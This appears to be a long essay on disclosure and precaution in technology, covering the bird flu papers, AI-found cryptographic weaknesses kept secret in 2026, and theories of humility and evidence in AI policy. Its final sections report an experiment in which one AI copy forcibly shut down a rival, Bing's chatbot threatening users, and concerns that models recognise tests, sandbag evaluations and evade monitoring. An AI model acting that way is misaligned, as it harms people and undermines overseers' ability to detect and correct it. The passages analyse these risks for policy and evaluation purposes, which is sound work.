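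Suppose that 20 laboratories independently make the same discovery, and that publication by any one of them would do more harm than good. Each laboratory is careful and has only a 5% chance of wrongly judging publication to be safe. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64%.

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can arise without malice or recklessness because the decision falls to whichever group is most optimistic, much as an auction tends to go to the bidder who most overestimates the lot's value. The same problem arises with releasing open weights.

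The three philosophers proposed several remedies. The groups can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they cannot talk, each can allow for the curse by considering that if it is the only one inclined to publish, it has probably made a mistake. Or each can defer to a vote or a legitimate institution, even if it still believes it is right.

If the 20 laboratories relied on self-doubt alone, each would have to cut its error rate from 5% to about 0.26% to bring the overall chance of a harmful release down from 64% to 5%. Requiring agreement among the laboratories achieves more. The calculation below also assumes that each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a beneficial result to be harmful.

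| Laboratories that must approve before anyone publishes | Chance that a harmful result comes out | Chance that a beneficial result stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 26% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 8% | almost 0 |
| 11 (a majority) | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 20 (all) | almost 0 | 64% |

The bottom row shows the main objection to deference. If every group has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, and good disclosures are blocked as often as bad ones were made before. A majority vote avoids both problems in the calculation because the laboratories' errors are assumed to be independent. In practice, the laboratories may share a mistaken assumption or an interest in silence, as the locksmiths did. A researcher who finds that her industry's main product is dangerous should not take her colleagues' unanimous preference for secrecy as strong evidence that she is wrong. A vote would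 also require somebody to tell all 20 groups the secret.

Deference is in tension with Zollman's finding that a community may need a few people to keep acting on an unpopular view. The two results can be reconciled by considering whom a mistake would harm. A doctor who keeps testing an unpopular treatment puts her own patients at some risk, and everyone else learns from the outcome. But a laboratory that publishes a dangerous method exposes everyone, and if the outcome is bad, people learn from it too late to prevent the harm.

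Journals also face the unilateralist's curse, because one journal can publish a paper that others have rejected. In 2018 a journal published a paper by the virologist David Evans and his colleagues describing how they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Two leading journals had already rejected it.

### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to withhold biological findings was in 2011 and 2012. The bird flu virus H5N1 seldom infects people, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections had died. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. The US National Institutes of Health had partly funded the work. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science and Kawaoka submitted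 his to Nature.

The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, which recommended in December 2011 that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not compel the journals to do this, but the editors were willing to consider the cuts if the government set up a way to share the missing details with scientists who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which they later extended to about a year.

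The recommendation lasted just over three months. In February a World Health Organization meeting, where flu researchers were heavily represented, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Its members had learned that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets that caught it through the air than many had supposed. They had also heard that the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. And nobody had found a workable way to share the details with only some scientists. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending the revised paper abroad. Nature published its paper in May and Science in June, both in full.

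Bostrom's categories help explain why withholding was so difficult. The board was trying to contain a data hazard when the idea was already public, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The benefits were also uncertain, and critics doubted that anyone was monitoring wild viruses closely enough to use the findings. Nobody has publicly traced an outbreak or an attack to the papers, but that is weak evidence that publication was safe, since even people who opposed it thought misuse unlikely in any given year. The dispute gives clearer evidence that the timing of review matters. Once two teams had finished the experiments and written them up, the board had few good options. It would have had more if someone had asked for its advice before the work began.

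### Codes that nobody has proved safe

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private, is a harder case than flu. Its main methods rely on mathematical problems that seem too difficult to solve in any reasonable time, though nobody has proved that they are. People trust a method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. Mill gave almost the same reason for trusting Newton's physics, which everyone had a standing invitation to refute. But in cryptography a successful criticism may also help attackers, because the best way to show that a code is weak is to show how to break it.

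Most secure websites depend on one of two older families of cryptographic methods, RSA and elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations very fast, could break both. Nobody has built one that large yet, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already adopted "post-quantum" standards to replace the old methods. The main standards rely on the geometry of lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

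In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two improved cryptographic attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One was on HAWK, an experimental post-quantum method for digital signatures, and the other was on a deliberately weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publication carried little risk. HAWK's developers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the day after publication. According to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, the model took about a week to develop the attack on the cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

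### The lattice papers

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic privately gave several outside cryptographers new results about lattices. It also sent drafts to the US government. News of the results soon began to leak. A timeline in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, begins on 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly sitting on cryptographic "bombshells". The next day Nature published an article about whether AI had cracked internet encryption, which it called a rumour in the headline. On 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted its title in scrambled form. Readers had unscrambled it by the next morning.

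Anthropic published four papers that evening. The outside reviewers, who had just formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), issued their own verdict at the same time. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why a real mathematical advance posed no practical danger. The main result was a quantum algorithm for problems on "structured" lattices, the kind behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. For a lattice made of a fixed number of components, each of size *n*, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. Cryptographers had expected much faster growth, so increasing *n* adds less security than they had thought.

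The standards, however, keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding more components. At the sizes in use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. The reviewers estimated that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against even the weakest version of the standards. But they expected other researchers to improve the attack soon, and they advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods and to design systems that can switch quickly if one method fails.

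The two weeks of secrecy angered some people. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), Knodel instead blamed the commentators and wished that everyone had waited for the disclosure. She found it ironic that announcing a group meant to give calm advice had fed the rumours.

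Both complaints are partly justified. The result was harmless at practical sizes, so the delay protected nobody from an attack. But Anthropic could not be sure of that without asking people able to check, and two weeks is a short time for checking new mathematics. Anthropic could have avoided some of the alarm by announcing early that the result was under review and that the reviewers had found no practical threat so far.

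### The weaknesses that remain secret

The second set of findings was more serious. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, issued a joint statement with the White House's cyber office and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. They said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and did not name the discoveries or the cryptographic methods affected.

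The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum methods faster. According to *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agency told them to find and remove several methods that the government had not approved for those networks, including some that secure ordinary websites and cryptocurrencies. The agency did not write that anyone had broken these methods. It suggested that larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, might serve as a stopgap.

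Readers immediately tried to infer the weakness from this list. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred that the secret might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", though he warned that cryptographers use this word differently from most people. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a briefing, advised everyone to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced they would move away from P-256. None of this established what the weakness was, but within two days the refusal to name an algorithm was protecting much less than it had at first.

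In the same week, news came out that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of an article by the German news site Heise. The agency wanted any further research confined to small teams that coordinated closely with it. The Financial Times reported that the request followed a discovery separate from the lattice papers. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid, but he too saw no immediate danger.

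In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Both companies brought forward the replacement of their own vulnerable systems by several years, to the first half of 2027, and neither announced a pause.

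VandeHei (2026) added the next day, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that private talks had been going on since the summer and also involved Google, to a lesser extent. He wrote that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. He could not establish whether all of them had complied with the request to pause. He also reported that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew.

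### Restrict, disclose carefully or publish

The case for restricting the research itself, and not only its publication, runs as follows.

1. Organisations will need years to replace the affected methods. A presidential order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.
2. Foreign governments are already storing encrypted messages that they cannot yet read. No later repair will protect those messages.
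3. The companies guard their own findings, and a thief could take them. Some intelligence officials fear that China will do so.
4. So each further step towards a practical attack creates something that an enemy could steal and use long before the repairs are complete.

This argument is strong because it does not depend on anyone publishing carelessly. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* makes the related point that people have recently broken into AI companies using the technology those companies build. If VandeHei is right that computing power is the main remaining obstacle, then deciding not to use it is a real safeguard.

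The argument overlooks that a pause by two or three American companies does not bind anyone else, and that it stops those companies from learning which replacements are sound. The lattice papers, for example, lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, on which the main new standards depend, and raised its confidence in unstructured ones. A government that is telling everyone to switch to new standards has good reason to want them tested. Small teams in contact with the NSA could do some of that testing, but outsiders would have to take the results on trust.

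Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She accepts that defenders may need time before details come out, and she welcomes coordination among AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers. But she thinks nobody can count on keeping mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would leave defenders ignorant without stopping their adversaries.

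The events partly support her argument. At least two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third group with similar models could do the same. But few others can match OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so their success shows less about what a weaker laboratory could find. Goldwasser also has a commercial interest, which Fortune disclosed beside her article. She co-founded a company that sells tools for computing on encrypted data, a technique that usually relies on lattices. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement, and they too would prefer to keep working. None of this makes the argument wrong, but Goldwasser and both companies have a stake in it.

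Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favoured the most disclosure. He criticised the official communications on the evening of 2 December and wanted those who knew about the weaknesses to publish them, or at least to name the affected algorithms. Cryptocurrency owners have a particular reason to want this information, because they may have to move their own funds to safer addresses, whereas a bank can replace its systems centrally. A bank can also reverse a fraudulent payment, but nobody can readily reverse a theft on a public blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency.

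Soghoian's reasons for wanting more disclosure apply to everyone. He argues that without solid information, organisations will panic into hurried upgrades that cost more than planned ones and can bring down important systems. They must also rely on the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust because it has an interest in keeping other people's codes breakable. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and would lose access if they spoke. NIST published a statement on 3 December, but it named no algorithms and did not appear to address the secret findings. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks the procedure leans towards secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the underlying mathematics.

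Publishing the methods would shift the offence-defence balance towards attackers much more than naming the algorithms would. Attackers could use the methods at once, while most defenders could only do what the NSA has already told them to do, which is replace the old systems. Full publication at this stage is therefore hard to defend. Naming the algorithms is still an attention hazard, because it would show a rival where to focus its computing power, but only a few algorithms protect most of the internet, and any serious rival is probably studying all of them. A hospital or a small company could use the names to decide which of its hundreds of systems to replace first. The case for an official answer became stronger once Google and Mozilla had announced their move away from P-256, because well-connected companies were acting on information, or at least informed guesses, that others lacked.

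A name could still mislead if several methods share the weakness or if researchers are about to extend it. The people who know may have reasons of this kind that they cannot give. Mill's argument runs into this difficulty whenever critics cannot see the material in dispute. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* proposes short, dated public assessments as a partial remedy. These would state what reviewers have established, what must stay confidential, what people should do now and when to expect the next update. The proposal is modelled on the public reporting about the asteroid 2024 YR4. In February 2025 the European Space Agency put its chance of hitting the Earth at 2.8%, and a week later, after more observations, at 0.001%, and anyone could follow the change. Five experiments with a total of 5,780 participants also found that admitting uncertainty generally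 reduced trust only slightly.

CIRG could write such assessments, and its report on the lattice papers comes close. CIRG has asked AI companies to share both their failed and successful attacks, and how much effort they spent on each. Sharing these would make public much of what defenders need, since a method that has survived a determined attack by the best models deserves more confidence. A list of failed attacks would also help attackers relatively little.

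### The export controls of the 1990s

The American government had tried to restrict cryptography before. Until the 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it, because officials wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies could readily export only weak products, typically with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days using about 120 computers.

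The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him under the export rules for three years, then dropped the case. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing encryption code but refused to do the same for a disk containing the same code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued the government so that he could publish his own encryption method. A federal judge held in 1996 that computer code is a form of speech, and an appeals panel sided with Bernstein in 1999. The full appeals court had agreed to rehear the case when the government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000.

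By then the controls had done lasting damage. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted encryption keys deliberately weakened to comply with the export controls, and that attackers could exploit this.

Opponents of restriction often cite this history, which shows how hard it is to stop mathematics at a border. But the export controls of the 1990s restricted encryption itself and left ordinary users with weaker protection. The secrecy of 2026 covers ways to break encryption, while officials urge everyone to adopt a stronger form of it. Zimmermann's program also fitted on a floppy disk and ran on any home computer. The recent discoveries came from unreleased models held by a few companies, so they are easier to contain as long as those companies keep their lead and their security holds.

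An older and closer parallel dates from 1974, when IBM researchers designing a cipher for the American government discovered a powerful general way of attacking ciphers. They strengthened their design against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the attack secret. Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered it and published it around 1990. In Britain, the government mathematician Clifford Cocks secretly invented what became RSA in 1973, and three academics in America reinvented it in 1977. Secrecy therefore kept the knowledge from the public for about sixteen years in the first case and four in the second, when rediscovery had to wait for a talented person to take up the same problem. If models that anyone can download match today's leading models within a year or so, as Patel expects, the companies' target of mid-2027 looks prudent and the federal deadlines of 2030 and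 later look very late.

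## Humility about what we know

The officials and companies who set deadlines for replacing old cryptography had to guess how soon a rival might rediscover a secret weakness. People who must decide before they know enough are often told to be humble. That advice can mean at least three things, which can lead to different policies.

### Three meanings of humility

Fallibilism is the view that our beliefs could be wrong. It is compatible with great confidence, since an engineer can be almost certain that a bridge is sound and still let an inspector look for cracks. But it doesn't establish how likely she is to be wrong, so she can't use it to decide whether to close the bridge.

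A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events to which she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Anyone can check this, given enough forecasts and a record of what happened. But a well-calibrated forecast isn't always informative. A forecaster who gives every day the same long-run chance of rain is well calibrated, but she can't tell a farmer which days are more likely to be wet. And nobody can check calibration for an event without precedent, such as human extinction.

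Modesty about control means doubting how reliably people can bring about what they intend. A chemical company may correctly estimate how often a valve will fail but wrongly assume that its staff will always shut the plant down in time. Tabarrok's distrust of government steering is this kind of doubt, and it also applies to a company that expects to repair a dangerous AI system after releasing it.

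Arguments about AI often mix claims about forecasts with claims about control, which need separate evidence. "Nobody knows what AI will do" is a claim about forecasts. Someone who concludes from it that governments should leave AI alone must also show that intervention would probably do more harm than good, and someone who concludes that companies should stop building AI must also show that they could not control the result.

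### Popper's small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper turned fallibilism into a political method in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He opposed utopian planners, who want to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint, and recommended what he called piecemeal social engineering. A reformer who follows his advice does roughly this:

1. She picks a definite evil, such as unemployment or disease, rather than an ideal to aim at.
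2. She changes one institution at a time and works out beforehand what should happen.
3. She compares the result with what she expected and looks for side effects that nobody wanted.
4. She corrects or reverses the change before she goes further.

Popper's reasons were partly scientific, since a government that changes everything at once cannot tell which change caused which effect. He also thought that a utopian plan would need a few people with great power, and that they would suppress complaints, including those that could have helped them see the plan was failing. So his method needs open inquiry as well as caution. It allows substantial reforms, and his examples included health and unemployment insurance.

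AI companies sometimes work in a similar way. In a reply to critics that thezvi reprinted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In between, only selected partners could use them, mainly to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. He accepted that parts of this could have gone better. Still, the step was small and reversible, and Anthropic could learn from it. Releasing open weights is not reversible, however cautious the developer was beforehand.

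Popper's method is harder to follow when several companies are competing. Each may see its new model as a modest step from the last one, but society experiences all the companies' steps at once. If five companies release stronger models in one month and online fraud then rises, an investigator will struggle to tell which release was responsible, or whether any was. Popper warned against reforms so large that nobody could disentangle causes from effects, and many small releases can create the same problem without anyone having planned it.

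### Jasanoff's four questions

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relations between science, law and politics at Harvard, thought governments had become too confident in methods such as quantitative risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. In a 2003 article, *Technologies of Humility*, she argued that these methods favour what experts can measure over what they cannot, and that they can close off political argument by making a decision look purely technical. She wanted governments to add "technologies of humility", meaning habits and procedures rather than machines. She organised them around four topics, each with a question. The table applies these questions to an invented case, a hospital considering buying an AI system to decide which emergency patients doctors see first.

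| Topic | Question | What the hospital might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | What is the purpose? | Is the trouble slow sorting of patients, or too few doctors? |
| Vulnerability | Who will be hurt? | How will the system treat people who cannot describe their symptoms in the local language? |
| Distribution | Who benefits? | Who saves time or money, and who bears the risk of a mistake? |
| Learning | How can we know? | If a patient dies after the system ranks her too low, will anyone find out why? |

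Framing comes before the rest, because even careful researchers can miss a danger if they frame the problem too narrowly. In Jasanoff's example, a government that tests chemicals one at a time will not find out what happens to people exposed to several at once. An AI company that tests one model in isolation could similarly miss what happens when thousands of copies interact.

It is hard to learn from an accident when people disagree about what caused it. The hospital might blame the software, the supplier might blame the nurses who trusted it, and the nurses might blame the shortage of doctors that led the hospital to buy it. Jasanoff thought that experience can usually be interpreted in several ways, and that institutions tend to notice only the interpretations that fit how they already think. She therefore wanted people outside the institution to help interpret what had gone wrong.

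The four questions are good at uncovering neglected harms, but they don't show whether the benefits outweigh those harms. Patients already die waiting in slow queues. A hospital that asked these questions only about the new system, and not about the arrangement it would replace, would be biased towards leaving things as they are.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Popper and Jasanoff both assume that people can still change course after they learn something. The British scholar David Collingridge doubted this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, he argued, a society can change it easily but doesn't know which changes it needs. By the time the harms are clear, so many people depend on it that changing it has become slow and expensive. He recalled that a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust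 they threw up from untarred roads. Decades later, people understood much more about how cars affect cities, but they had already built their cities around cars.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He advised governments to choose options they could easily correct, actively look for signs of error, and keep alternatives available so that no single technology became indispensable.

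Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They think its effects will be unusually hard to foresee, partly because new abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. One of their examples is FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, expected to be too hard for AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25% of them, up from 2% for earlier models.

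Kolt and colleagues infer that the case for strong intervention may weaken over time, even though knowledge improves. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing a border does most good in the first days, when the government knows least. The comparison supports acting early only if officials have some idea which border to close. They usually do with a virus, but with AI they may not, just as the commission that worried about dust did not.

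Early rules can also outlast their purpose. Companies hire staff to comply with a rule, officials build careers on enforcing it, and established firms may come to like it because it burdens newcomers. The dilemma therefore applies to regulation too, which is why Kolt and colleagues want rules that adapt. They note that the European Union's AI Act lets officials revise its list of high-risk uses but does not specify what information should lead them to do so. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, since no rule can cover every contingency. Judged by Popper's method, however, the omission seems to have a drawback, because a government that never works out what it expects from a rule will find it hard to notice that the rule has failed.

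### When waiting is worth the cost

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied how to decide whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain and development is permanent. A planner who preserves the area can still develop it later. Arrow and Fisher showed that if she expects to learn more, she should give preservation some extra weight now, even if she has no particular dislike of risk. The extra weight is an option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

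Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 100, and a 10% chance of causing permanent damage of 800. Waiting a year would reduce the benefit to 90.

| Choice | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 | +10 |
| Wait, find out whether it is safe, and deploy only if it is | 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 | +81 |
| Wait, find out nothing, and deploy anyway | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 800 | +1 |

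Waiting a year is worth 71 more than deploying at once if the year settles the question, and 9 less if we learn nothing. Humility is therefore a reason to delay only if we would learn from the delay. People who call for a pause in AI development should explain what researchers would do during it and what they could expect to find out.

The research need not settle everything to justify waiting. Suppose a year of testing would catch a fraction *d* of dangerous technologies and never raise a false alarm. The average result of waiting is then 1 + 80*d*, which beats deploying at once when *d* is above about 11%. A test that misses half of all dangerous technologies would still bring the average to +41. If the same test also wrongly stopped one safe technology in five, the average would fall to about +25.

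This result depends on the damage being permanent. If the developer could withdraw the technology at the first sign of trouble and keep the loss to 50, deploying now would average +85, which is better than a year of perfect testing, because early use would be the way to learn with the least loss. On these numbers, Popper's small steps would then be better than waiting.

The result also depends on the 10% chance of damage, which for a new technology is usually a guess. At 12%, deploying now averages −8, while waiting for a perfect test still averages +79. At 0.1%, deploying now averages about +99 and waiting only about +90. People who disagree about the risk can both reason correctly about option value and still disagree about whether to wait. Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody else deploys the technology in the meantime. If a rival does, the developer who waits gives up part of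 the benefit, and society may suffer the damage anyway.

### How much evidence should come first

Both sides of the AI debate appeal to ignorance. Some argue that governments should not restrict AI yet because nobody has shown it to be catastrophically dangerous, while others argue that companies should not release it yet because nobody has shown it to be safe. The precautionary principle is a family of rules about which side should have to prove its case. This question arose in California in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. He wanted rules "rooted in science and fact". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

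Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence favours doing nothing.

1. The companies that build AI hold much of the evidence about it, and they disclose what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.
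2. Researchers find some harms much easier to measure than others, and a disaster without precedent leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.
3. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore neglect the risks that are hidden, hard to measure or new.
4. So its earliest rules should be ones that produce evidence.

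To support the last step, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, such as requiring developers to register their largest models, assess risks and report serious incidents.

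They also argue from history. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and the physicist Fred Singer used similar language against climate policy in 1990. These examples show that an industry can demand evidence to delay action, but they are a weaker guide to AI. The US Surgeon General had concluded by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were resisting evidence that existed. The evidence that AI might escape human control is much thinner, and people with no financial interest in AI can recognize this too.

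The case for acting on demonstrated harm is stronger than the tobacco comparison suggests. Governments have too few inspectors to guard against every disaster people can imagine. Evidence of a harm also helps them see what sort of rule might work. If criminals are using cloned voices to rob bank customers, for example, a regulator can tell banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. It is much less clear what a regulator should require to address the fear that AI will escape control. Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to that of existing computer systems. A rule against the wrong danger can also do harm, by delaying a useful medical tool or favouring the companies that can afford lawyers.

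These positions are closer than they look. In 2024 seventeen scholars called for evidence-based AI policy, and Casper and colleagues criticise them at length, partly because five had business ties that the article did not disclose. But the seventeen asked for a high standard of evidence only where a policy was "highly committal", and a duty to register a model hardly is. The remaining dispute is mostly about what process rules cost. Casper and colleagues call the cost practically negligible beside the risks of AI, but it should be compared only with the portion of those risks that the rules would remove. The cost is probably negligible for a company that spends billions of dollars on a model, but it may not be for a small developer that falls under the rules because of a badly drawn threshold.

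### California's plan for producing evidence

After the veto, Newsom asked three senior academics to advise him on what the state should do instead. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, and at least four other contributors were among the seventeen scholars, and the advice shows how far the two camps overlap. It keeps Casado's test of marginal risk, but it also counts prediction, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, alongside harms that have already occurred. Bommasani and colleagues observe that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do terrible damage.

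They recommend several ways to produce more evidence. Developers would publish information about their training data, safety practices and pre-release tests. Outside evaluators would check those claims, with legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. Employees who reported dangers would have protection from retaliation. An adverse event system would collect reports of harm after release, much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects. California turned some of these recommendations into legal duties later in 2025.

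Each measure fills a different gap. An outside evaluator may find a danger that the developer overlooked, while an employee may reveal one that the developer concealed. User reports can uncover harms that no tester anticipated, but only if the victims notice the harms and connect them with AI. A person turned down for a job because an AI system misread her application may never know she has anything to report.

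Bommasani and colleagues draw on the history of the energy industry, whose own records described the risks of climate change while the public argued about whether those risks existed. They do not assume that AI companies have the same motives. They recommend a "trust but verify" attitude, which applies fallibilism to a company's claims about itself.

Between their draft of March 2025 and the final version in June, they saw growing signs that AI models could help beginners make biological or chemical weapons. In May, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The company acted without waiting for demonstrated harm or claiming to have proof of danger. This was a fairly low-risk response to uncertainty, since it could relax the safeguards later.

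### A low risk that tests might miss

An informative recent example of outside evaluation concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The company raised its rating of the risk of serious harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one controlled experiment, copies of Mythos 5 competed for resources in a shared workspace, and one forcibly shut down a rival.

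Anthropic based its rating on the judgments that its models were unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases. It also listed ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than researchers think and behave differently during them. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari describes a related worry that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

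In October, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

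Those two judgements are consistent. A doctor may think that a healthy young patient probably doesn't have a rare disease, while knowing that the available test misses most cases. If the hypothetical technology with a 10% chance of being dangerous passes a test that catches nine dangers in ten, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1%. If the test catches only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 9%. For Jurkovic and colleagues, most of the reassurance came from what the models could not yet do. That reassurance weakens whenever a developer trains a more capable model, whereas a good test could be used again.

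The review has its own limits. The reviewers called it relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

METR had more access when it examined a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research beyond what people could manage. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that existed on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

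More access did not remove the uncertainty. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. That reason may well be sound, but now only the few people who saw the material can answer Jasanoff's question about how anyone can know.

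Anthropic once had a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, complained that the company had dropped it. Amodei, as thezvi summarises his reply, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Considering the option value of a delay partly supports both positions. Stopping would achieve little if the company spent the time waiting, and a rule that ignored this could be harmful. But METR has identified research that could make a delay worthwhile, because tests that models cannot recognise and monitoring that catches more of what they do would help Anthropic detect a larger share of dangers. The company has less reason to develop these first if it is free to continue without them.

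## Precaution and errors that cannot be undone

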